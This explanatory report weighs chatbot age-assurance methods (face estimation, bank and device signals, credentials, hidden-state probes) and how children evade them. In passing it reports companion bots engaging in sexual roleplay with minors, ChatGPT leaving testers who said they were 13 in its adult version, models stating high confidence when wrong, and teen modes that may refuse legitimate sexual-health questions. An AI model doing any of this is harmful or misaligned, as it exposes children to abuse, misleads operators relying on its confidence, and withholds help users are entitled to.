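Accuracy also depends on photo quality. NIST found larger errors on webcam photos from border crossings than on office portraits of the same people. For Yoti's latest algorithm in the 2025 edition, the MAE for ages 18 to 24 was 4.3 years on the border photos and 3.3 years on the office portraits. Errors may be larger still on a selfie that a teenager takes in a dim bedroom.

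### The cutoffs at 13 and 16

NIST finds smaller errors for children than for adults, but a seven-year buffer makes little sense at a cutoff of 13, because requiring an estimated age of 20 would send most teenagers to a second check. Rijo cites Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, which considers current methods reasonably good at separating adults from minors but knows of far fewer that can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

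Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested age assurance at these younger ages. It assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The technologies included document checks, estimates based on faces or hand movements, and inference from information a service already had. The government concluded that age assurance was practical and achievable.

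The trial's results were less encouraging for users close to an age cutoff. Identity Week's *Australia's under 16 social media ban* reports that errors on either side of 16 are inevitable and that companies will need other methods to correct them. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*, the final report acknowledged problems with the cutoff at 13, though the technology was improving quickly.

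Face scans estimated age to within 18 months in 85 percent of cases, according to Particle.news' *Australia's Age Assurance Trial Finds Tech Viable*, a news summary that appears to draw on preliminary results. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies a mean absolute error of about ten months, less than half the best figure in NIST's 2025 results for young adults. Younger test subjects, easier photos or a favourable choice of systems could each explain part of the difference. Without the subjects' ages and the error rates on each side of the cutoff, an operator shouldn't plan around the figure.

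The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial's report had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed, and that some members resigned in protest. The trial's treatment of bias is also disputed. A statement in Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* defended the trial but called for the software to be trained further to improve its accuracy at ages 13 to 15 and across Australia's ethnic groups.

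In *Part A*, the main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, the evaluators write that they couldn't examine privacy and security deeply enough to clear all 48 participants. The trial therefore supports the claim that the technology can work but doesn't certify any particular product.

### Bank, card and phone records

Banks and phone companies often already know a customer's age. Rijo lists several checks of this kind that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective, including the four in the table. In each case, the operator needs to receive only a yes or no.

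| Record | What the user does | What the check looks for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Logs in to the bank and agrees to share an age result | Whether the bank's record makes the customer 18 or older | The user has no account at a participating bank |
| Credit card | Enters the card details | Whether the card is valid, since British issuers accept only adults | A child enters a parent's card |
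| Mobile phone | Confirms a phone number | Whether the network has lifted its filter on adult content, as British networks do for customers who prove their age | A parent holds the contract for a child's phone |
| Email address | Enters an address | Whether the address is in use with services typical of adults, such as a mortgage lender | A young adult has used few such services |

NIST's face tests don't cover bank and card checks. A face check estimates the age of the person in front of the camera, with some uncertainty, while a bank check uses the account holder's exact birth date, even if someone else is using the account. If a father's card is saved on the family computer, the card check gives the same result for him and his 12-year-old daughter.

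Card checks are also less reliable in some countries than in others. In the United States, parents can often add a teenager to their credit card account, so a valid card there is weaker evidence that its holder is an adult. Debit cards are even weaker evidence because banks issue them to children.

### Age signals from phones and app stores

A phone can pass an age bracket to the chatbot's app. Whoever sets up the account enters a birth date, and the operating system or app store works out the bracket, for example under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. The app requests the bracket and never sees the birth date. Some American laws now require such signals, and Anthropic's app already uses them in some states.

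The age signal a device sends to apps is only as accurate as the birth date entered at setup. If a ten-year-old entered a false birth date to get an adult account, every app on the device will receive a signal for an adult. The same happens if a mother gives her son her old tablet without changing the account. If parents set up a child's account with the right date, the signal is more accurate than any face scan, and it stays accurate because the device updates the age bracket on each birthday.

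Some phone makers now check users' ages themselves. Biometric Update reported that Apple was turning on age filters by default for iPhone users in Britain and requiring an age check to change them. An "adult" signal from such a phone may rest on more than a birth date the user typed in, so a chatbot operator should find out how the phone maker established the user's age before trusting the signal.

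The signal describes the account on the device, not the person using it. It also reaches only apps that request it, so the chatbot may receive no signal when a girl opens it in a browser on a school laptop.

### Reusable credentials

A *reusable credential* lets a user prove their age once and use the result at many services. The user passes a check with an issuer, such as a bank, a state or an age-checking company. The issuer then sends the user's phone a short digital statement, "over 18", with a signature that only the issuer can produce. When the chatbot's operator requires proof, the phone sends it the statement, and the operator's software checks the signature against the issuer's public key. Changing a single character of the statement would make the signature invalid. The operator learns that the user is over 18 without needing a name or birth date.

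Some age-check products already use tokens. The Age Assurance Technology Trial describes one-time and reusable tokens from Yoti. It also describes One Click Group's tokens, which are each tied to a single device, and the company uses face recognition and a liveness check to make sure that the right person presents them.

A valid signature proves who issued the statement, but it doesn't make the original check more accurate. If the issuer used a face scan that estimated a 17-year-old's age as 25, she can pass as an adult at every service that accepts the credential. A separate scan at each service might have caught the error. Issuers can limit the problem by requiring a document or by making credentials expire.

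A child can also use a parent's credential when the parent lends them an unlocked phone. The operator can ask for a new selfie and have software compare it with the photo from the original check, but this brings back the errors of face matching.

An "over 18" credential can confirm that a user is an adult, but a user without one may be either a child or an adult who never applied. To admit teenagers but not younger children, the operator would need a different credential, such as "over 13", and an issuer that can verify it.

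### People who cannot complete a check

Some adults have no usable identity document. They may never have learned to drive or travelled abroad, their passport may have expired, or they may have lost their papers when they fled a country. Credentials and bank checks don't help them if they need the same document to get the credential or open the bank account.

Many older adults avoid this problem because they pass the face scan, but few young adults do. A 50-year-old without papers would probably pass. If one 18-year-old in ten had no document or record that the second check accepted, 97 of the 1,000 in the earlier example would be unable to prove their age.

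Other adults have documents but can't take the photo, like the blind or low-vision forum user whose face check at Anthropic kept failing. NIST records how often the software produces no estimate. Most algorithms almost never fail this way, but one in the 2025 edition failed on 4.3 percent of border photos. NIST used photos taken by officials, so its figures don't show how many people would fail to take a usable picture on their own.

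Teenagers without documents have difficulty when the cutoff is 13 or 16, because they have to show that they are old enough. At a cutoff of 18, a 17-year-old can use the teen version without proving anything. Many 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a driving licence nor a passport, and they are usually too young for a credit card. They also look close to the cutoff age, where face estimates are least reliable, so they are likely to be asked for a document or card that they don't have.

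The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* examines systems that offer several checks in turn, which can reduce errors if the later checks use different evidence. A second face scan adds little for a teenager without identity documents. A parent could vouch for her age instead, and Squire Patton Boggs' *New report tests digital age checks in Australia* lists parental consent among the methods the trial covered. But someone has to confirm that the adult is her parent, and a 16-year-old who has left home may have nobody to ask.

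## What do the errors cost children and adults?

A minor mistaken for an adult gets the adult version of the chatbot, so the harm to her depends on what that version allows. Some of the worst examples come from companion apps. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025) describes tests by Common Sense Media in which such bots engaged in sexual roleplay with people of any age. One bot would play out a scene between an adult and a minor.

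When a system fails to recognize that a user is eight, she also gets worse answers, even if she never sees anything sexual. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 out of 5 when they had no sign they were answering a child, well below their scores when told the child's age.

When an operator loosens the adult version of its chatbot, mistaking a minor for an adult does more harm, even if the error rate stays the same. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed its planned erotic mode, partly because they expected minors to get around the protections.

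An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can keep using it and stops seeing ads. If she only wants help with a spreadsheet, she may never notice the error. But if she asks for something the teen version restricts, she has to give it up or send an outside company a selfie or an identity document. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". According to TechRadar, adults made similar complaints about age estimates on YouTube and Instagram.

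Some errors have more serious consequences than a refused roleplay. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that it might, in rare cases, involve law enforcement when a user it had identified as under 18 was in acute distress. An adult mistaken for a minor during a crisis could face a police visit under a policy written for children. Zhang and colleagues advise against taking high-stakes action on a text-based age judgement alone, and recommend human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases.

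Correctly flagging a user as a minor can do harm too. Suppose a 16-year-old asks how soon she has to take emergency contraception. The answer is the same at 16 as at 26, and she needs it quickly. If the teen version refuses to answer, she is worse off than if the system had taken her for an adult. OpenAI lists topics that ChatGPT's teen version treats with extra care, but the list doesn't mention sexual health, so we can't tell from it how ChatGPT would respond.

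The dependence on alarming words that Misra and colleagues found is some reason to worry, because a model that depends on such words could refuse a question about contraception and still recommend a series rated for adults. They repeated the test on one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, describing the user as a child, as 13, 14, 15 or 16, or as a high-school sophomore, and the pattern held every time.

### A threshold for treating someone as a minor

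An operator can turn these costs into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a user is a minor, C_minor the cost of treating a minor as an adult, and C_adult the cost of treating an adult as a minor. The expected costs of the two choices are

treat as an adult: p · C_minor

treat as a minor: (1 − p) · C_adult

Treating the user as a minor is the better choice when the second cost is no larger than the first, which happens when

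p ≥ C_adult / (C_adult + C_minor)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If missing a minor is nine times as bad as misflagging an adult, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. It is 0.5 if the errors are equally bad, and 0.01 if missing a minor is 99 times as bad.

The threshold also depends on what the operator does to the people it flags. If closing an adult's account is ten times as bad as restricting it, C_adult rises from 1 to 10 and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 10/19, or about 0.53. A score between those two thresholds could therefore justify switching off romantic roleplay but not a ban.

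The girl who opens by asking for a boyfriend roleplay is a borderline case under this rule. If adults and minors are equally likely to send that request, and one user in ten is a minor, her *p* is 0.1. On a service where one user in fifty is a minor, her *p* is 0.02. She then gets the adult version unless the operator considers a missed minor at least 49 times as bad as a misflagged adult.

So far the rule assumes that treating a real minor as a minor costs nothing. If she loses useful help worth *H*, the threshold becomes

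p ≥ C_adult / (C_adult + C_minor − H)

With costs of 1 and 9 and an *H* of 4, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.17. Once *H* is as large as C_minor, restricting the user is never worthwhile, even if the operator is certain she is a minor. Emergency contraception is plausibly such a case and sexual roleplay isn't, so a single threshold for the whole chatbot makes little sense. C_minor should include only harm that the teen version would prevent. Bernard and Hendrix list dangerous medical advice among the states' allegations against OpenAI, and if the teen version gives the same bad advice, identifying the teenager doesn't prevent that harm.

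#### Confidence is not probability

The rule needs a real probability, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor substitute. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six language models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were students aged 17, 28 and 45. With no other context, DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88 percent but was right 23 percent of the time, less often than the one in three expected from guessing.

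Across the matching tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. For DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, confidence had no detectable relation to correctness. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Three texts can't show how common the problem is, but an operator who set a threshold of 0.1 on such confidence scores couldn't predict the error rates.

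The operator can correct this by calibrating the score. It groups many users of known age by score and calculates the share of minors in each group. That share, adjusted for the service's base rate, estimates *p*. The confidence scores from Zhang and colleagues' system would be a better starting point, at least on their synthetic dialogues, where they achieved an average precision of 0.957, compared with 0.882 for the same model asked directly. An average precision of 1 means that every minor ranked above every adult. But scores that rank users well can still be badly wrong as probabilities.

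### What happens to a thousand users

In Zhang and colleagues' test, their system found 90.4 percent of minors and wrongly flagged about 6.2 percent of adults as minors. We can apply these rates to a service with 1,000 users, assuming that 10 percent are minors.

minors caught: 100 × 0.904 ≈ 90

minors missed: 100 − 90 = 10

adults misflagged: 900 × 0.062 ≈ 56

The system flags 146 people, and 56 of them, or 38 percent, are adults.

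If only 2 percent of users are minors, a flagged user has a 23 percent chance of being one. Flagging that user is still right if missing a minor is 9 times as bad as misflagging an adult, because the threshold for flagging is then 10 percent. Flagging stops being worthwhile only if missing a minor is less than about 3.4 times as bad. So we can't use the share of adults among flagged users to judge whether a system is acceptable without also deciding how bad each error is.

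An operator with verified test users could put its own error rates into the same formulas, in place of these rates from synthetic conversations.

### Adding an external check

An operator can use the prediction to decide who has to prove their age. Suppose an external check wrongly passes 5 percent of minors and correctly passes every adult. The real error rate for minors varies widely with the method and the user's age. If all 1,000 users face the check, 5 of the 100 minors get through and all 900 adults have to prove their age.

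If only flagged users face it, the number of adults checked falls from 900 to 56. But the 10 minors whom the prediction missed never see the check, and 5 percent of the 90 it caught pass as adults:

minors missed: 10 + 90 × 0.05 ≈ 14

| Approach | Minors missed | Adults asked for proof | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| External check for everyone | 5 | 900 | 0 |
| Prediction alone | 10 | 0 | 56 |
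| Prediction, then a check for flagged users | 14 | 56 | 0 |
| Minors' protections for everyone | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Even a perfect external check would leave 10 of the 14 misses, because those come from the prediction. An operator using this combination therefore gains more from better prediction than from a stricter document check. The total could be somewhat below 14, because a flagged minor has to attempt the check to pass it. On ChatGPT the check is usually an optional appeal, and some teenagers won't attempt it.

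Compared with checking everyone, the combination spares 844 adults a check and misses about 9.1 more minors, or one more minor for every 93 adults spared. Checking everyone is the better choice only for someone who thinks missing one minor is worse than making 93 adults prove their age. This ratio stays the same if the operator checks users only when they ask for restricted material, and only a fifth of adults and a fifth of minors ever ask. If minors ask more often than adults, the case for checking everyone who asks is stronger.

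Some adults can't complete an age check. If one in fifty can't, checking everyone shuts 18 adults out of the adult version, while the combination shuts out about one.

The operator could also check everyone's age and keep running the prediction on those who pass. A minor would then have to get past both. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about one minor in 200 would do so, or an average of 0.5 among the 100 minors. But all 900 adults would have to prove their age, and the system would still flag 56 of them as minors afterwards, which few people would accept.

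Giving everyone the protections meant for minors misses no minors and requires no age checks, but it restricts all 900 adults. Compared with prediction alone, it restricts 844 more adults to avoid 9.6 missed minors, or 88 adults per minor. That tradeoff is easy to accept for blocking help with suicide but hard to accept for blocking romantic fiction. The protections also have to suit minors. If they wrongly block the answer about contraception, the operator will refuse it to 1,000 people instead of 146.

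### Which adults does a text-based system misflag?

The misflag rate could average 6.2 percent and still be 2 percent for some adults and 30 percent for others. Nobody appears to have published rates for second-language writers or for adults with learning disabilities. Zhang and colleagues couldn't have measured them, since their dialogues are synthetic and all in Chinese. The available evidence is indirect and concerns the kinds of writing that models associate with youth.

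In Lee's study, the 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. With no other context, DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials. Each model had to use every label once, so each of these mistakes also labelled an adult's answer as the teenager's. When Lee revealed the true ages, some of DeepSeek's explanations put the error down to treating enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as adolescent. These explanations are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, but a model could plausibly mistake adults who write casually or make grammatical errors for minors.

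Context also changed the results. A one-sentence reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63 to 84 percent but had no measurable effect on the three weakest models. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 percent when told that the answers came from a community-college biology final. The models were choosing from three ages, which a live service doesn't offer. When Lee asked for an age without giving options, no model came within about three years of the 17-year-old's age more than a third of the time.

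In a much larger study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age or other personal traits, then had Llama 3.3 70B sort the users into four age brackets. Its weighted F1 score was 0.51, barely above the 0.48 of a conventional classifier using simpler features.

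The model correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It treated contemporary interests as a sign of youth. For example, it placed older people who discussed 3D-modelling software in younger brackets. For users it eventually placed correctly, it typically needed 70 percent of their history before its estimate stopped changing. The youngest bracket was 18 to 24, so the study can't show how many adults the model would have mistaken for minors, but it does suggest that enthusiasm for new technology can make an adult seem younger.

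A system may confuse fluency with age when people write in a second language. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that English proficiency was easier to read from a model's hidden states than age was. If the minors in a probe's training set write simpler English than the adults, the probe could learn to detect simple English and then flag a 40-year-old who started learning the language last year. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would be easy to test.

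Software that detects AI-written text is known to make more errors on some groups' writing than on others'. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) traced the detectors' errors to the narrower range of words in essays by people writing in a second language. Turnitin, which sells such a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most chat messages are shorter than that, though an age predictor can combine many of them. The same paper found only anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI text. None of this work concerns age, so it can suggest which groups to check for uneven errors in age prediction, but not how large those errors are.

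Adults whom the model misflags as minors may also have trouble correcting the error through an external check. A recent immigrant may not have a document that the checking company accepts, and a 19-year-old whose writing looks young may also fail a selfie age check. Operators can't measure the problem by counting successful appeals, because that count leaves out adults who give up or can't complete the check. They would need to compare misflag rates in a test group of verified adults that includes enough second-language writers and people with learning disabilities.

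### The dispute over how to weigh the errors

Child-safety advocates are most concerned about minors who are mistaken for adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* recommends that nobody under 18 use social AI companions, and that developers do more than ask users their age. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* says companies should have to show that their products "err on the side of caution" with underage users, and calls for outside audits of OpenAI's age prediction. Both positions imply a low threshold for treating a user as a minor. Common Sense Media's comes close to requiring proof of age from everyone who wants a companion.

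Free-expression groups usually focus first on adults. An adult who has to identify herself before discussing something lawful may decide not to discuss it, and no count of misflagged users will include her. On this view, the 900 adults in the first row of the table are harmed even if all of them pass the check. The argument also applies to teenagers, who lose access to lawful information when a chatbot refuses too much. Someone who takes this view will consider 93 checks a heavy burden for catching one more minor, while a parent whose child was harmed may consider it trivial.

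Some people oppose age checks because they doubt the checks work, not because they weigh the errors differently. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, calls age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media regulation. It prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and more control for parents. Its objection is largely about how much harm the checks prevent, which evidence could settle, whereas how many adults to inconvenience to avoid missing one child is a value judgment.

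*The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) argues that misflags mainly harm users, while missed minors mainly harm the website's operator and, in theory, society. This leaves out the harm to the child, which is hard to accept after the deaths described in the lawsuits. But it fairly describes the incentives of a company that may be sued over a missed minor or lose a misflagged adult's subscription. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. The threshold for flagging users as minors that is best for a company's finances may not be best for children or adult users.

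Stewart and colleagues found no regulation or earlier study that set an acceptable error rate for age checks, so they chose their own limits for their tests of children's voices. At most 5 percent of answers could wrongly place a child over 13, and at most 1 percent over 18. A limit on missed minors isn't enough by itself, because an operator can meet it by flagging everybody. A regulator would also have to limit how many adults are wrongly flagged as minors, or state how many such errors it would accept to catch one more minor.

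OpenAI's policy is to use the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age, which implies that it considers missing a minor much worse than misflagging an adult. But its system left the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers in the adult version after they said they were 13. Even if half the people who say they are 13 are adults joking, leaving them all there is right only if misflagging an adult is at least as bad as missing a child.

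## How do users get around each method?

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of an age check on people who aren't trying to fool it, but a 15-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot might try. The visa applicants in NIST's photos had no reason to look older, and the synthetic teenagers in Zhang and colleagues' dialogues weren't hiding their age.

The best evidence on evasion comes from Britain, where many services introduced strong age checks in July 2025, and from Australia, where social media platforms have had to keep under-16s from having accounts since December 2025. Most of this evidence concerns pornography, games and social media, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

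### British surveys

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the British government in May 2026. In its report, *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), 39 percent said they had got round an age check at least once, and another 14 percent had tried and failed. But the question covered tick boxes and typed birth dates as well as face scans and documents. About a quarter of the children had pretended to be someone older, most often with a false birth date. Only 11 percent of that group (under 3 percent of all the children) mentioned using a parent's or relative's identity details, and fewer mentioned a disguise or an altered image.

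In Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 5 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got round a strong check, such as a face scan, photo ID or card details, in the past year, and 16 percent said they knew how. The 5 percent is a share of all teenagers surveyed, including those who never faced a strong check. In the BMG survey, only 45 percent of children had faced one. If the same was true of Ofcom's sample, about one in nine teenagers who faced a strong check got round it. The true rate could be higher, because children may be reluctant to admit this to a researcher.

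Tracking data suggest a bigger problem on dating apps. In December 2025, 12 percent of 15- to 17-year-olds who were online visited at least one of the three most popular apps, the same share as before the rules took effect. Visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some got in. The sample was small, at 118 teenagers. Some may have got in without evading the checks, because several dating services scanned faces without requiring an estimated age above 18, and scans used this way can pass almost half of 17-year-olds by mistake. Two of the four services that Ofcom examined also had no liveness check. Ofcom reports that the services have since begun to fix both problems.

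A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, which helps if a service checks ages only where the law requires it. Ofcom estimates that daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the rules to 2.2 million afterwards, but its data don't show how many were children. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) found no evidence that children were turning to VPNs to avoid the new checks, but the 2026 surveys show that some do. In Ofcom's survey, 5 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. In the BMG survey, 10 percent said they had made their device appear to be abroad to get past a check. An operator can prevent this by checking ages in every country. A VPN doesn't change what a user writes, so it wouldn't affect an age estimate based on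 the conversation.

### Australia: most children didn't need a trick

Australia's online safety regulator surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the under-16 rule and about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The children who still had accounts gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

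| Reason for still having an account | Percent |
|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked for proof of age | 50.2 |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1 |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2 |
| Another workaround, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0 |
| A parent helped | 10.9 |
| The child opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5 |
| A VPN | 7.4 |

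These figures provide little evidence of how well a strong check stops a determined child, because so many of the children never faced one. If the platforms started checking everyone, children could borrow documents or get help from parents more often.

Some platforms also made their checks easy to beat. eSafety's March compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), describes platforms that let children attempt the same check more than ten times, although good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old had a one in ten chance of passing each face scan and the attempts were independent, her chance of passing at least once would be 41 percent after five attempts and 79 percent after fifteen. The real increase is probably smaller, because face software tends to misjudge the same person in the same direction. At least one platform invited users who had already given an age under 16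 to take a check that could raise their recorded age.

Other Australian figures make evasion look more common than it is, because the ban restricts accounts, not viewing, and a child can watch some platforms without logging in. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reported that 85 percent of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media six months into the ban. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, apparently about the same study, adds that many used their own accounts, alternative accounts or shared ones. In the regulator's survey, 81.5 percent of children had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, almost twice the share who had an account, which means many of these users hadn't evaded a check.

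### Other people's accounts

A child can get past an age check by using an adult's verified account or by having an adult complete the check. In an Internet Matters survey of 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, 26 percent of parents had allowed their child to get round a check, according to Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act*. StartupNiti's *UK survey reveals children bypass age checks, parents often permit it* reports that 17 percent of parents had actively helped. It also reports that 9 percent of children had used someone else's login and 8 percent another person's device, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all the children or only of those who had evaded a check. In a BMG Research survey, only 4 percent of children said a parent had helped them past a check. The BMG sample was older, and parents and children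 may mean different things by help.

An external check usually happens once and then covers whoever uses the account. Ofcom found that many services never repeat it. An estimate based on the conversation keeps running, so it can notice when a child takes over. Suppose an operator starts from a 1 percent chance that the person typing on a verified adult's account is a child. In the earlier example of combining clues, a message about a chemistry test multiplied the odds by 9 and one about a phone curfew by 19. Together they would raise the chance from 1 to 63 percent:

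(1/99) × 9 × 19 ≈ 1.73, and 1.73 / 2.73 ≈ 0.63

ChatGPT loses this advantage because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. Ofcom suggests that services consider repeating checks after suspicious behaviour or a new login, and a running age estimate could help detect that behaviour. The second check has to differ from the first, but eSafety found that some platforms responded to signs of a child by offering the same face scan the child had already passed. Even a stronger check fails if the child's father took the first one and is available and willing to take the second.

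### Services that don't check

Children can also avoid a check by going elsewhere. In the BMG survey, 53 percent had deliberately chosen a site, app or game because it had no age check or one that was easy to beat. Many were looking for games or messaging apps rather than adult material.

The clearest measurements come from pornography sites. Ofcom used software to record the sites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 visited over 28 days. Eight percent of the children visited a pornography site. Half of those children went only to sites with age checks, and most visits to pornography sites lasted less than ten seconds, so the checks probably turned many children away. The other half reached at least one site without a check. One 14-year-old boy visited one pornography site in an earlier round of the study, before the checks were introduced, and 25 in the later round.

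Website traffic shows a similar shift. Visits to pornography sites that introduced checks in July 2025 fell sharply, while 10 of 17 sites without checks gained visitors. One of them grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. These totals include both adults and children, so they don't show how many children moved.

Australia offers a weak test of whether children turn to chatbots when another service shuts them out. Three months after the rule took effect, children were using messaging platforms more often, and more of them were using Pinterest and BeReal, which the regulator hadn't listed as restricted. They reported no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots. But few children had lost all their accounts by then, so a shift to chatbots might not have shown up yet.

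A child who finds one chatbot too strict can move to another that doesn't check ages, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a suitable computer. Neither method works in either case unless whoever runs the model chooses to use it. A probe can easily read the hidden states of an open-weight model, but the person running the model can switch the probe off with as little effort. The British and Australian surveys don't show how many children switch to such chatbots or models.

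A check at sign-up gives every user a reason to leave, including adults who would pass. Most users never notice an internal estimate, so it doesn't push them to leave. But the users it restricts do notice, and a 15-year-old who can no longer roleplay with a chatbot boyfriend may switch to a companion app with fewer protections.

### Hiding age in a conversation

The simplest way to get around an internal age estimate is to claim to be an adult, because nothing in the model's hidden states can verify the claim. A 15-year-old who says she is 32 would presumably get an adult reading. That reading could also last, since the probe that Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández trained on Llama could usually still detect a stated age several rounds later. Zhang and colleagues' system looks for contradictions, so it might catch a lie that the user later contradicts, but it can't check a consistent one.

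False claims also make the evidence itself less reliable. The weight of a claim to be an adult depends on this ratio:

share of minors who make the claim / share of adults who make it

Suppose 0.5 percent of minors and 5 percent of adults make a claim that suggests they are adults, a ratio of 0.1. The claim then lowers the chance that a user is a minor from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If minors learn that the claim works and 5 percent of them start making it, the ratio rises to 1 and the operator can no longer infer anything from the claim. An operator that keeps using the old ratio will treat those minors as almost certainly adults. To avoid this, it would need new data from after the launch, including conversations with minors who had been hiding their age.

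Some teenagers sound like adults without trying, as the 17-year-old in Lee's study did. Their writing style has no effect on an external check.

Short prompts can also lead a model to overestimate a child's age. When Stewart and colleagues cut transcripts of 8- to 11-year-olds from 30 seconds of speech to six, Gemini's average age estimate rose from 11.3 to 16.2 years, and Nemotron's rose from 14.9 to 22.4. The wording of the question also affected the results. When asked whether the speaker was over 13, Nemotron classified only 1.2 percent of the short transcripts that way. An operator could reduce this problem by treating a short prompt as weak evidence instead of accepting the model's best estimate.

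A new account starts without the evidence the old one had built up about the user's age. eSafety found that some platforms' behaviour-based predictions seemed to take months, rather than weeks, to flag a likely child with high confidence. A child who opens a new account every few weeks might never use one long enough to be flagged.

Ofcom has indirect evidence that predictions of this kind miss many children. It compared the number of users that four social media services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used those services. Some of the services' figures were consistently lower. Part of the gap may come from people who use a service without logging in, whom only Ofcom's estimates include. The rest could be children who lied about their age or children whom the predictions missed. The comparison didn't test a probe on hidden states, but a probe would have to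 classify the same kinds of users.

Users may find it easier to hide their age from a probe than to hide a cyberattack. Someone who wants help with an attack eventually has to describe what it should do, and Google's probes look for that description. But a girl can ask for a romantic roleplay without revealing anything about her age.

She does have to keep it up, however. A borrowed licence needs to work only once, while a running estimate gets another chance every time she writes. If she lets slip a clear clue on 5 percent of days, the chance that she does so at least once in 30 days is

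1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The same arithmetic applies to adults. If the system wrongly flags each adult on 1 percent of days, and the errors are independent, it will flag 26 percent of adults at least once in a month. An operator that acts on a single flag will catch more children who pose as adults, but it will also restrict many more adults.

The experiments by Chen, Neplenbroek, Zhang and their colleagues didn't ask users to hide their age, so we can't tell from their results how far accuracy would fall if users did. A direct test would have teenagers of verified age chat normally and then try to pass as adults. Researchers would compare how many teenagers the system missed in each case, while keeping the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors fixed. They could also have a language model rewrite the teenagers' messages in an adult style, to test the system against a disguise that takes no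 skill.

### Adults who pose as children

An adult usually gains little by posing as a child to a chatbot, because the chatbot then becomes more restricted. One exception is an adult who claims to be a child in order to start a sexual roleplay. The chatbot should refuse that request whatever the user's real age, so refusing it doesn't require an age check.

The danger is greater on a service where users can contact one another, since an adult might pose as a child to reach children. Most external checks are poorly suited to this problem because they let people prove they are old enough, and an adult who wants to seem younger can decline to show a document. A face scan can exclude someone who is plainly middle-aged, but it can't reliably distinguish a 19-year-old from a 16-year-old.

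Conversation-based estimates have a different weakness, because an adult may be able to pass as a child. A probe trained on role-played children, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, has learned from imitations, so it would probably accept a good imitation from an adult. The chatbot itself can also accept a false age, as ChatGPT did when adult testers claimed to be 13.

Someone can also falsely report an adult as a child, hoping to get the adult's account restricted or closed. Some platforms guard against this by treating a report as a reason to run an age check, not as proof. The Australian regulator found that others asked parents to prove their relationship to the child, for example with a letter from a lawyer, before acting on a report about the child's account.

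## What does each method reveal about its users?

An operator can estimate a user's age from the hidden states the model already computes to answer, without collecting a document. But the estimate is new information about the user, and the operator decides how long to keep it and what to use it for. An external check collects data such as a photo of a passport or a scan of a face, and usually gives it to another company.

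### What an internal estimate leaves behind

Suppose the 15-year-old mentions her chemistry test and the probe produces a score of 0.90. If the operator's software uses the score to choose a policy and then deletes it, the operator knows little that it couldn't have read in her message. To combine clues during a conversation, the software has to keep a running estimate, which is a single number. To recognise her next week, it has to attach that number to her account. Her account is then labelled "probably a child", and she may not know about it.

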